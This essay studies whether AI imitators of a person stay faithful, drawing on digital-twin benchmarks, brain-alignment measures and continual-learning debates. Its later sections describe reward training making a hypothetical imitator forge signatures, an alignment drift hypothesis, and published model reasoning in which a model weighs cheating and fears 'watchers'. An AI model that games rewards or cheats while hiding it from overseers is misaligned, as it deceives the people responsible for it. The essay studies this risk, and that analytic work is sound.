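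Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives a normalised score of 92 per cent, but much of that score requires no knowledge of the person. Always guessing the most common answer in the sample matches 59.3 per cent and gets a normalised score of 75 per cent. Agents given only demographic facts such as age and race matched barely more, 60.4 per cent. The share of the gap that agents closed between 59.3 per cent and the person's own consistency of 79.5 per cent is more informative. Agents given the interview alone closed half of the gap, and those given the interview and surveys closed about two-thirds.

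This shows that the agents captured a substantial amount about individuals, and a further check supports it. Park and colleagues compared the best agents with a generic agent given no information about any individual. The best agents agreed with the person they were modelled on for 73 per cent of answers and with the generic agent for 64 per cent. Agents given only demographic facts agreed more often with the generic agent than with the person they were modelled on.

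The agents seem to need little of the interview. When Park and colleagues deleted 80 per cent of each transcript at random, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. The interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten, and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. Like Gwern's modular scheme, an agent that reasons this way fills the gaps with what is typical of people.

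The agents did worse in the games, where each choice was an amount of money on a scale from 0 to 1. The best-informed agents were off by 0.29 on average, compared with an error of 0.28 from guessing the average choice for everyone. The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. Agents given interviews or surveys were also worse than agents given only demographic facts at predicting which participants would give more, although for interviews alone the difference could have been chance. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how those values translate into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. That should worry anyone planning to copy Maria from what she says about her work, because her job is to decide where money goes.

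### Digital twins built from survey answers

In this line of research, a digital twin is a language model that answers as a particular person after reading that person's earlier answers. The public dataset Twin-2K-500 contains answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Its makers reported that digital twins were 72 per cent accurate on held-back questions, or 88 per cent after normalising.

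Peng and colleagues gave these twins a harder test. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and asked the twins the same questions. The studies had 164 outcomes. The table compares the twins with versions of the model that were given less information about each person.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
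|---|---|---|
| More than 500 survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Nothing (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hundreds of a person's answers to the demographic facts barely improved the twins' accuracy. It did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins' answers track the differences between people on the same question. Suppose Maria rates a proposal 2 out of 7 and a colleague rates it 4. Twins given only demographics might both rate it 3, while twins also given the earlier answers might rate it 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the sec­ond pair shows that the colleague liked the proposal more.

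A correlation of 0.197 is still weak, since it means the twins' answers account for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues note that Park and colleagues had reported a much higher correlation, but had calculated it across questions for each person. A correlation calculated that way can be high simply because everyone agrees with certain statements and rejects certain others, so it measures less well what sets one person apart.

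The twins stayed too close to the underlying model. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Twins also gave more socially desirable answers and showed knowledge that their originals lacked. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version fine-tuned on the survey data, but the best correlation was 0.232. Using Centaur as the underlying model made the twins worse.

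The contrast with Park and colleagues' agents may come partly from the newer model and partly from the interviews. The questions also differ. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which people discuss at length in a two-hour interview, whereas many of Peng and colleagues' questions covered topics that the earlier surveys hadn't. Peng and colleagues' test is more relevant to a copy that has to act in new situations.

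Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the original Twin-2K-500 test with six more models, some of them from 2026. Accuracy was again 68 to 72 per cent. Most correlations on single questions were below 0.3, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 effects that appeared among the human participants, such as a well-known reasoning bias. One question asked about a vaccine with a small risk of harm, which roughly 45 per cent of people typically refuse. In each of the five models with reported figures, fewer than 10 per cent of the twins refused it, and in two models almost none did. If Maria's caution about side effects were of this kind, her twin would probably lack it.

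### Following people over time

Maria's imitator would have to cope with a changing world. Zhang and Ma began testing this with a survey that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic. They gave the twins the correct date, a description of what was happening at the time, a wrong date, or invented events. The models usually registered this information, but it made little difference to how accurately most of them predicted people's answers. With Gemma-4-31B, for example, accuracy stayed between 78.4 and 78.8 per cent whatever information the twins received.

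This tests whether a twin takes account of the date, not whether a copy still matches its original several years later. Peng and colleagues' participants came back after the data collection, but they answered new questions, so it is hard to separate changes in the person from failures of the twin. *Identity from the Outside* calls Park and colleagues' results the strongest evidence on how faithfully a system can copy a person, but points out that they come from recorded answers, with no long-term follow-up and no judges who know the person well. A spouse or an old colleague might notice something that a questionnaire misses.

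### Testing a copy of one person

The published scores are averages over a thousand or more people, so they give Maria's trustees only a rough idea of what to expect for her. They also come mostly from data collected for research. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes a lack of twins built from the mixed records that organisations already hold, and Maria's messages and decisions are much more like those records.

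The trustees could run a better test themselves. They could train the imitator on her first twelve years and test it on the last three, so that the test includes whatever changed. They could have her judge some old applications again to measure her consistency, and count only the cases where her colleagues disagreed with her. They could also let the imitator handle a simulated year alone, so that its early mistakes affect its later choices.

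Such a test would be too small to measure agreement precisely. If the imitator matched Maria on 30 of 40 contested applications, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 86 per cent. That would be good evidence that it had learned something particular to her, since guessing would match about half. But it would not show how the imitator would handle the once-in-a-thousand forgery.

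More testing would narrow the range, but only for situations like those in the test. To cover other situations, the engineers would have to ask Maria about invented cases, and could then compare the imitator only with what she says she would do. Park and colleagues' games suggest that people's accounts of themselves may be a poor guide to what they do with real money. Maria may also have no answer for some situations. If the charity's budget grew a hundredfold, or governments began to ask the imitator for advice, she might need months of thought and several changes of mind before she knew what she wanted. Two imitators with identical scores could act very differently in the first month after such a change, and the trustees could tell them apart beforehand only by finding out how each one reaches its decisions.

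## Testing closeness inside the model

To find out whether Maria's imitator reaches its decisions the way she does, the engineers have to compare its internal states with hers. They can read every number inside the imitator, but for Maria they have only brain recordings. They also have to decide what kind of likeness they want. Mineault and colleagues separate the kinds using Marr's levels, a standard scheme from neuroscience. The computational level is the task a system performs, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. For example, the small networks that learned to add on a clock face performed the same task with different algorithms.

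Tests of internal closeness mostly concern the algorithmic level, because an imitator that runs on computer chips won't match Maria's machinery, and behavioural tests already cover much of the task.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

No unit in the imitator corresponds to a particular cell in Maria's brain, so researchers can't compare the two unit by unit. They can instead use *representational similarity analysis*, which compares the relationships between activity patterns in each system. Researchers show both systems the same items and record each system's pattern of activity for every item. Within each system, they calculate how much the patterns differ for each pair of items, often as 1 minus the correlation. A result of 0 means the two patterns rise and fall together, and 1 means they are uncorrelated. They then check whether the pairs that differ most in one system also differ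 most in the other.

Suppose the engineers use four applications, two for clinics and two for statues. One of each kind comes with a letter from the rural clinic that Maria trusts. The numbers are invented, with Maria's below the diagonal and the imitator's above it.

| | Clinic, letter | Clinic, no letter | Statue, letter | Statue, no letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, letter | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
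| Clinic, no letter | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Statue, letter | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Statue, no letter | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

Maria's brain responds to the two clinics in much the same way, whereas the imitator groups the applications by whether they have a letter. If the engineers rank the six pairs in each system and correlate the ranks, they get 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The score depends heavily on the choice of items. If every clinic in the test had a letter and no statue did, grouping by project and grouping by letter would give the same pattern, and the score could be close to 1. Maria's old files may be like that, which would explain why the imitator learned to rely on the letterhead.

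A high score may also reflect little that is specific to Maria, since most people's brains presumably distinguish clinics from statues. And the imitator might represent honest and dishonest budgets differently without that difference affecting its decisions.

Researchers can also train a network to represent things as similar when people see them as similar. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). They fitted a model to people's choices of the odd one out among three images, used it to generate many more such judgements, and trained several vision models on them. The vision models then grouped images more as people do, and they also performed better on images unlike their training data. The second result is more informative, because the training had aimed directly at the first. But the original judgements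 came from many people, so the models moved towards an average human. The judgements were also a form of behaviour, so the study doesn't show that the models process images as a brain does.

### Predicting brain activity

Another test is how well a model's internal states predict brain activity. For each neuron, or each small region in a scan, researchers fit a weighted sum:

predicted activity = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

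Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activities of the model's units when it processes an item. The researchers choose the weights w and the constant b that best fit part of the data, predict the brain's response to the remaining items, and correlate the predictions with the recordings. As with accuracy, they often normalise the result, here by dividing it by an estimate of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recordings.

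Binz and colleagues applied this test to Centaur, using brain scans of 94 people who had made repeated choices for rewards. Centaur was built by fine-tuning Llama on behaviour alone, yet its internal states predicted the scans better than Llama's did. This is evidence that learning to predict people's choices can make a model's representations more useful for predicting their brain activity.

This result doesn't show that Centaur chooses as people do, because activity in parts of the brain varies with choices and rewards, and a model that predicts choices in such games has to keep track of both. The result is also about people in general. The researchers used the same Centaur for everyone and fitted separate weights for each participant, so whatever was particular to a participant went into those weights.

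A model can also predict brain activity for uninteresting reasons. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so scans taken a few seconds apart look alike. If researchers randomly split the scans into fitting and test data, most test scans will have been taken within seconds of a scan in the fitting data. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found that with such random splits, a feature encoding only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than a language model did. Even an untrained language model predicts brain activity fairly well, which they traced to the length of each sentence and the sentence's position in the text.

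Speech models have a similar problem, because much of their success in predicting brain activity comes from low-level features of sound rather than meaning. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) tried to correct this in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* by fine-tuning speech models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. In three model families, the tuned models relied less on low-level sound to predict activity in brain regions that process meaning. They also did better on language tasks, which gives some support to Donoso's hypothesis that brain data can teach a model something its ordinary training data lacks.

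Moussa and colleagues wanted a better model of how people understand speech, not a copy of any one listener. A follow-up, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025), trains a model on several people's scans together so that it transfers more easily to new people. Maria's engineers would also need to check that their model predicts her brain activity better than a colleague's.

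The actress objection would apply even with perfect recordings and careful statistics. A system that worked out Maria's thoughts by some inhuman method would still represent those thoughts, so its internal states would predict her brain activity well. Its score could therefore rise as it got better at predicting Maria, even if it had not become more like her. A poor score is more informative, at least when the recordings are good, because it suggests that something in Maria's brain has no counterpart in the imitator.

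### From imitating movement to predicting neurons

The best evidence that imitating behaviour can produce brain-like internal states comes from rats. For *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues recorded rats' movements and trained a network to reproduce them with a simulated rat body. The training used no brain data. The network's internal activity still predicted the activity of neurons in two brain areas involved in movement, the motor cortex and part of the striatum, better than any measured feature of the rats' movements did.

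Neurons in these areas vary their activity with how a rat moves, so any description of the movement will predict their activity to some extent. The network's advantage in that comparison suggests that it had also learned something about how the brain produces movement.

In 2025, Aldarondo and colleagues corrected the paper because a bug in their code had made them discard many usable neurons. The reanalysis covered 2,654 neurons in the striatum and 1,177 in the motor cortex, up from 1,249 and 843. They report that the conclusions still hold, with effects of similar size.

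The result is less relevant to Maria than it first appears, because the network didn't have to choose the rat's actions. It was given the postures that the real rat was about to adopt and computed the forces needed to reach them. An equivalent system for Maria would be given the word she was about to write, "declined", and would compute how to move her hand, without needing any of the judgement that led her to decline.

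Two systems are also more likely to have similar internal states when they face the same physical constraints. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) compares this to completing a drawing of a vase from part of its outline. Many shapes fit the partial outline, but far fewer do if you know that vases are usually symmetrical. Similarly, a realistic body and known neural wiring rule out many ways of producing a movement.

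*MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a faster version of the virtual rodent method that also works for other species, shows how much imitation adds to these constraints. A network trained from scratch to move a virtual rat at a set speed succeeded, but with a jittery gait unlike a real rat's. Another network controlled the body through a component already trained to imitate rats, and its footfalls followed a pattern much like a real rat's. It could not go faster than about 0.6 metres a second, near the top of the range in its training data, whereas the network trained from scratch reached 2 metres a second.

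Even so, Zhang and colleagues warn that their networks don't necessarily reproduce the animal's real motor commands, because many combinations of forces can produce the same movement. Their virtual rat has 38 motors that turn its joints instead of muscles. They suggest adding recordings of muscle activity or of the forces between the feet and the ground. A system that imitates Maria's letters has no body, so it may have many more ways to match her behaviour while working differently inside.

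All this work is about rats in general, since the recordings came from several animals and the virtual body is a standard one. Wang-Chen and Ramdya reserve the term "neuromechanical digital twin" for a model of one individual animal that researchers continually update with new measurements.

*A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) notes that Aldarondo and colleagues' network could only follow a recording, and trains one that can also generate movements without a target. When the new virtual rat moved at random, its movements were about as varied as those in the real recordings. It can also learn tasks such as foraging, switching between random exploration and directed movement. If such a network's internal states also predicted a rat's neural activity while the rat was choosing where to go, that would be much better evidence that the network had copied a decision-maker.

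### A shared model fitted to individual mice

A model can also learn directly from neural activity. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice while the mice watched videos. They used data from eight of the mice to train a "core", a network meant to capture what different mice's vision has in common. They then froze the core and fitted only the parts specific to each new mouse. These parts account for where the mouse is looking, how its running and pupil size affect its responses, and how the core's output relates to each recorded neuron's activity.

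Models with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes of recordings from each of the four test mice to reach a normalised score of 0.65 on new videos, whereas models trained separately for each mouse needed more than an hour. The fitted models also predicted responses to kinds of image absent from training, such as moving dots and drifting stripes. For neurons that responded strongly to lines at a particular angle, the typical error in predicting that angle was 4 degrees.

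The model learned some things beyond the activity it was trained on. In one mouse, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons and then mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope. Each neuron in the model has a list of weights that determine how it draws on the core. Wang and colleagues used these weights alone to predict which of 11 anatomical types a neuron belonged to, and were right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent by chance. In related studies, the weights helped predict which neurons connected to each other.

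This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a model of one individual's brain. It also gives some support to Gwern's bet that a general model plus a little personal data can capture much of an individual. But the model covers only parts of the visual system, in mice passively watching a screen. Mice probably differ less in how they see moving stripes than people do in how they judge a budget. Much of what is individual in each model also just describes the particular neurons under the microscope, rather than what makes one mouse behave differently from another.

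The model may also be organised differently from the brain it predicts. Signals in a real visual cortex pass through a hierarchy of areas, but the model predicts neurons in all these areas from the same final output of its core. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* cites a similar concern from other research, that networks optimised to predict neurons might fail to capture this hierarchy. Wang and colleagues' model could be an excellent tool for studying vision without reproducing the order in which a mouse's brain processes what it sees.

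### Changing the internal states

Similarity analysis and brain prediction can show that a system contains certain information, but not whether it uses that information. To test this, researchers can change an internal state and see whether the system's behavior changes. Suppose the engineers find a pattern of activity that appears whenever the imitator reads a letter from a source it treats as reliable. They run the imitator on an application backed by the rural clinic, but replace this pattern with the one it produces for an unreliable source. If the imitator now rejects the application but still reads the budget the same way, the pattern is doing part of what trust does in a person.

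To show that it plays the same role as Maria's trust, the engineers would need to make a matching change in her brain, which is hard even in animals. According to Wang-Chen and Ramdya, researchers can control small groups of neurons with light, or affect whole regions or cell types with drugs, but they mostly can't impose a precise pattern on many neurons. With Maria, the engineers could only change what she reads or hears, which limits them to behavioural tests. A good one might be to tell her that the clinic has new owners and see whether she and the imitator revise the same decisions.

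Interventions on the model can also mislead. The engineers might force it into a state it would never enter by itself, so that its response reveals nothing about how it normally works. Or the model might be able to produce the same output by several routes. Blocking one would then change nothing, and the engineers might wrongly decide that it didn't matter. Wang and colleagues removed the part of their model that processes running and pupil size, and its accuracy fell by 2.8 per cent. That shows how much these signals help the model predict neural activity, but not what they do for the mouse.

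Careful interventions can reveal differences that no behavioural test could find. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a point's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same layout of units to reproduce the skull. They trained it by gradient descent, the step-by-step correction used for most neural networks.

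The two skulls look identical, but the networks generate them differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and both halves of the face depend on the same units. In the trained copy, the halves become symmetrical only in the last layer, and the units before it show a disorderly patchwork. Varying individual connections in the Picbreeder network opened the skull's mouth or made one eye wink, while varying them in the copy produced only meaningless distortions.

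Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation "fractured" because it represents one idea in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. They compare the Picbreeder network to a human brain and the copy to a language model trained to mimic it, though they admit the analogy is imperfect. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that enough imitation will make a system work like its original, because the copy matched its original on every possible input and even had the same layout, yet produced the picture in a different way.

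However, the experiment is very small, and the copy only had to produce one fixed picture, so its training did little to favour a better organisation. Training a system to imitate Maria in thousands of different situations may do more to favour reusing what it has learned. There is also no evidence that Maria's brain is as neatly organised as the Picbreeder network.

Kumar and colleagues offer some evidence from an older large model, GPT-3, released in 2020. It correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. That suggests it didn't use one general method of adding. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but as the skull shows, a model can give good answers even when its internal organisation is fractured.

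*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) distinguishes between all internal representations that give the right outputs in the situations observed and the smaller group that also respond correctly when somebody intervenes on them. An imitator trained on Maria's files must have a representation in the larger group, but the files don't require it to be in the smaller one.

### Whether mindspace has a distance

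The usual measures of internal closeness fail at least one of the three conditions that define a distance in mathematics. A distance is zero only between a thing and itself, it is the same in both directions, and going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly.

Brain prediction fails the condition about direction, because the result depends on whether engineers predict the brain from the imitator or the imitator from the brain. Suppose Maria's brain contains one signal, and the imitator contains that signal plus an unrelated one of equal strength. The imitator's states predict everything in her brain, but her brain predicts only half of the variation in the imitator.

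Representational similarity analysis gives the same score whichever system comes first, but subtracting that score from 1 doesn't give a proper distance either. Suppose researchers treat each system's table of differences as an arrow and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two arrows. If the arrows for systems A, B and C point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, then A is 0.29 from B and B is 0.29 from C, but A is 1 from C. With a proper distance, A could be no farther from C than the sum of the other two distances.

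Using the angle itself fixes this, since 45 degrees and 45 degrees make 90. But the angle is a distance between tables of responses to a particular set of items, not between minds. Two quite different minds can produce the same table, as Maria and her imitator would if every clinic in the test had a letter. Interventions don't give a distance, because each one tests a single claim about what some internal state does.

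The main problem is deciding how much each part of a mind should count, and a better formula wouldn't solve it. If every neuron counted equally, large sensory areas could dominate the result, and Maria might be rated close to almost anyone with normal eyesight. If Byrnes is right that a fairly small part of the brain sets a person's goals, two people could be very close by this measure and want opposite things. Someone who wants a copy of Maria's judgement would weight the parts differently from someone who wants her memories to survive, and we can't tell from any recording which of them is right.

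The existing measures can support limited comparisons, though none of them amounts to a distance in mindspace. The engineers could scan Maria and several colleagues while they read applications on which they disagree, and check whether the imitator's pattern of similarities matches hers better than theirs. They could then alter the imitator's internal states to see whether its decisions depend on the features Maria says matter to her. If the imitator passed both tests, the trustees would have some reason to think that it is closer to Maria than to her colleagues in how it judges applications of that kind. They would still not know how close it is to her overall, or whether it would stay as close after another year of work.

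## Whether a copy stays close once it goes on learning

Suppose applicants start asking Maria's charity for solar-powered vaccine refrigerators, which she knows nothing about. Over six months she talks to engineers, funds two bad designs, and learns to judge which machines will last. An imitator trained on her earlier files would have to learn to judge them in much the same way to remain a copy of her. If it can't learn, it will fall behind her, and if it learns in some other way, it may reach conclusions she never would.

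Current language models mostly don't learn like this. If you explain something to one in a conversation, it usually won't remember it in the next, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out. People have two systems for learning, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly without overwriting old ones, and the neocortex gradually adjusts its connections. Training similarly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, but developers do this before release, and praise during a chat doesn't change the weights.

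### Byrnes's argument against learning to learn

In March 2026, Steven Byrnes argued that a system can't acquire continual learning through imitation. His examples of real continual learners are people and programs such as AlphaZero, which became superhuman at Go and chess by playing against itself. Each has a way of choosing what to do now and a rule that permanently changes how it will choose in future. These changes build on one another and can produce skills that nobody demonstrated. Byrnes says that no set of notes could give a 15-year-old what they would gain from 20 years in a profession.

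Byrnes then imagines a network trained to predict the moves of a game-playing program as the program practises, from its first random moves through a million rounds of improvement. Engineers freeze the network's weights and let it play. The original program would keep improving for another ten million moves, but he expects that the network would not.

The program improves because its weights change. The imitator's weights are fixed, so it has to reproduce the effect of those changes in its *activations*, the temporary values it computes while processing its input. Byrnes accepts that activations can mimic a few steps of learning, but he thinks the only practical way to find out where a learning algorithm ends up after millions of steps is to run it and change real weights. Engineers who do that have built the learner itself, and its improvement doesn't come from imitation.

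An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would avoid the problem. It could consider every possible program, find the one it was imitating, and go on learning as that program does. Training a real network, however, searches only among the computations the network can perform with fixed weights.

On this view, an imitator could copy Maria as she was before the refrigerators or, with later records, as she was afterward. After watching enough beginners, it could also reproduce their mistakes. But it would not acquire the process that changed her, at least not in a form that worked for a subject missing from its training data.

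### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes considers a model whose makers removed all trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from its training data. They then put linear algebra textbooks in its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time, and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not answer the questions or develop the subject further.

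The concepts in a linear algebra textbook build on one another, so a reader has to understand matrix multiplication before eigenvectors make sense. A model processes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, and later layers can't send information back to earlier ones during that pass. Byrnes argues that this limits how many unfamiliar ideas the model can build on top of each other. The model produces the next word with the same weights, so the textbook is still as unfamiliar as before.

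A student with the same books would also be lost at first. After a few weeks, though, her brain would have changed, and she would half understand sentences that used to be meaningless to her. Her notes help her because of this change. On the first day, the same notes would have helped her no more than another textbook.

Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run this experiment. His indirect evidence is that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, that models perform poorly with unusual private software, and that mathematicians had not seen them invent useful new conceptual frameworks. These observations fit his theory, but the first two also fit the weaker theory that models can learn new concepts from context, though much less efficiently than from training.

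### Notes, long contexts and small weight changes

One commenter replied that a model can get around the limit on layers by writing. Each word it produces becomes new input, so a conclusion reached in the last layer can return to the first. The model could write itself an explanation of matrices, and its stored activations from that explanation could then partly substitute for changed weights.

Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that adding the model's explanations would only make them longer. But those textbooks were written for people, and reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers and to try another when one fails. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this and that such training would be inefficient. Neither Byrnes nor the commenter can settle by argument whether some text could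 make a deep new concept usable within a single pass, and the answer may differ between models.

By one estimate, a person reads or thinks about 40,000 tokens a day, where a token is a word or part of a word. At that rate, Maria's six months with the refrigerators would come to about 7.3 million tokens, and three years to 44 million. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that some context windows already exceed a million tokens and suggests that models may not need to learn as brains do, just as aeroplanes don't flap their wings. It also gives reasons for doubt, including that the right information is hard to find among millions of tokens. A model that learns from context probably recombines concepts it already has. If Maria's imitator starts from a general model, that may be enough, since it has to learn about refrigerators rather than invent a branch of mathematics. But Wyeth's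 rule against pretrained models would leave it far fewer concepts to recombine.

Notes could shorten the record. *When Memories Get Good* proposes training models to write and use notes, with a penalty for length, but warns that the notes may become dense and hard for people to read. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* favours designs that keep more of a system's memory in text and less in weights. With such a design, the trustees could read why the imitator had stopped trusting a supplier. But Maria doesn't store her judgement as text, so a design that is easier to inspect may be less like her internally.

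Another commenter pointed to work published by Sakana AI in February 2026, which trains a second network to turn a document into a small set of weight changes almost instantly. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. With this method, a model in use can take in information through weight changes as well as activations, but absorbing a document is much easier than making months of changes that build on each other.

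### Learning to learn as the original does

Wyeth agrees that a frozen model with a long context probably won't be enough, although he says this view has made his predictions about AI worse. He now leans slightly towards betting that modest additions, such as occasional fine-tuning on a model's own reasoning, will solve continual learning. In his reply to Byrnes, he starts from a system that already has a strong continual learning algorithm and uses imitation to make it learn as the human does.

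To apply this to Maria, engineers would compare the imitator with her over long periods. In January, neither knows anything about refrigerators. The imitator then reads what she reads, updating its own weights as it goes, and in June the engineers compare its decisions with hers. If it has learned more slowly than she did, or drawn different lessons, they adjust the way it learns. Throughout, they train it to be like Maria, including in how she changes.

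Byrnes accepts that this could work in principle if the engineers had a family of learning algorithms that included the human one, but he doubts that they could find it by searching. Testing a learning algorithm requires running it, which takes so much compute that researchers usually adjust only a few settings this way. Even ambitious searches, he says, specify only about 100 bits, far less than the code of a learning algorithm contains.

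Maria's records would also contain few examples of her learning something new. They cover hundreds of decisions a year, but she may have mastered an unfamiliar subject only a couple of dozen times in fifteen years. The engineers would need to use data from other people to model most of how a person learns, and her records for the small part that is particular to her. As in Gwern's bet about brains, data from other people would fill the gaps in hers.

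Small experiments show that a network can learn a learning rule. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) trained networks to find their own continual learning algorithms, with a design where some weights change as the network processes input. The tests were small image-recognition tasks, and larger ones are needed, according to the paper. A commenter on Byrnes's argument trained a small network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs lasted 50 steps, and the commenter reported that the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. This is a counterexample to any claim that a network with frozen weights can never imitate learning, but the strategy only requires keeping track of a few averages.

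Byrnes is scathing about more ambitious experiments, in which networks imitate the learning histories of game-playing agents. He says they confuse learning a skill with learning how to learn. For example, if you watch a friend take an hour to beat a video game and then beat it yourself in five minutes, you have learned your friend's strategy. A better test would end the student's training record while the teacher was still improving and see whether the student then surpassed it. A commenter who thought one paper had shown this later agreed he had misread its graph.

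Byrnes proposed a similar test for chess. AlphaZero practises until it reaches a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and a network trains on the whole record of that practice. Byrnes is sure the network couldn't then continue to 3500 without changing its weights. Wyeth thought a future imitator could reach 3500 if it played about as many games as AlphaZero. Gwern described how a language model might do it by writing out possible positions, improving its estimates of them, and training on the results.

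Gwern's method changes the weights, so Byrnes had no particular objection to it. Byrnes and Wyeth mainly disagree about what would guide those changes. Wyeth wants imitation to teach the system a human way of learning. Byrnes expects that any practical learner would need an objective other than imitation, so its makers could no longer argue that it was safe because it only imitated a person.

### Evidence from proofs and long tasks

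Mathematics is one test of Byrnes's claims. A commenter pointed to a newly published system in which a language model writes proofs and a program called Lean checks them. The commenter thought its success made it more plausible that language models could keep improving by training on their own output, but accepted that the system probably hadn't produced useful new concepts.

That does not refute Byrnes's main claim. He accepts that a proof can be new and very difficult while combining concepts that mathematicians already had. A model that introduced its own concepts and built several further layers on them without retraining would be better evidence against him. Byrnes also replied that the system relied on Lean to check which proofs were valid, whereas people did mathematics long before such software existed. Maria has no such check either, and may wait years to find out whether a refrigerator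 was a good choice.

Success on long tasks is hard to interpret too. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, estimated in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Byrnes had argued that someone who had already read two billion lines of code could do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new. If he is right, a system could replace a person in a lot of work without learning as a person does.

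### How reward pulls a model away from people

Developers usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable than the people it imitated but also less like them. Byrnes imagines a program that learns to play Pac-Man by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts. If further training rewards only the score, the program will soon stop being kind, because kindness lowers the score.

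To limit such changes, developers often subtract the kind of penalty that appears in Donoso's formula, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy. For a single decision, the policy that gets the best balance of reward and penalty is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp[r(a)/β]

As before, π₀ is the starting policy, r is the reward, and β is the size of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

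The imitator in the earlier example forges a trustee's signature once in 1,000 decisions. If the reward function counts grants paid on time, forging a signature adds 1 to the reward. The table shows the chance of forgery after training with this reward.

| Size of penalty, β | Chance of forgery per decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 0.73% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

A large penalty keeps the imitator close to Maria, but it also stops the imitator from improving much on her judgement, because the formula penalises a forgery and a wiser decision in the same way. The penalty also limits only how far the imitator moves from the chosen starting point. If engineers trained with β = 1 for ten rounds and measured each round's penalty from the previous round's result, the imitator would end up forging 96 per cent of the time, even though no single round would have looked drastic at the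 start.

A post on Redwood Research's blog, written with Westover and Khandelwal, proposes a more general "Alignment Drift Hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if its developers select for alignment using fixed but unreliable tests. For example, if each update had a 5 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault and the tests caught nine in ten faults, the chance of missing at least one in 100 updates would be about 39 per cent. The post doesn't claim that the hypothesis always holds. Developers could improve their tests or return to an earlier version, but only if they noticed a problem.

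### Evidence of drift

Some strange evidence comes from model reasoning that OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published in 2025. In a talk that December, Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic read out a passage in which a model considers whether to cheat on a task. The passage repeats the phrase "they parted illusions", along with "disclaim marinade" and a worry that there might be "watchers".

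People don't write like that. Training could produce such language if the reward depended only on the final answer, because making the reasoning readable wouldn't increase the reward. Words might take on new uses, or persist as habits that didn't lower the score. We can't tell from the excerpt alone which of these happened, or even whether the reward caused the strange wording.

Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to get the impression of an alien mind that might betray you, but he finds the text hard to interpret. He also says that people who treat such failures as evidence should give equal attention to the many cases where models behave straightforwardly. The wording shows that the model's behaviour has moved away from human writing, but it doesn't establish whether the model's goals moved too, since a person can think in private shorthand and keep ordinary values.

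### Whether reward makes agents ruthless

Byrnes made a stronger claim in February 2026, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. He first observes that an AI that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds the rare actions that work, and he sees only two practical explanations.

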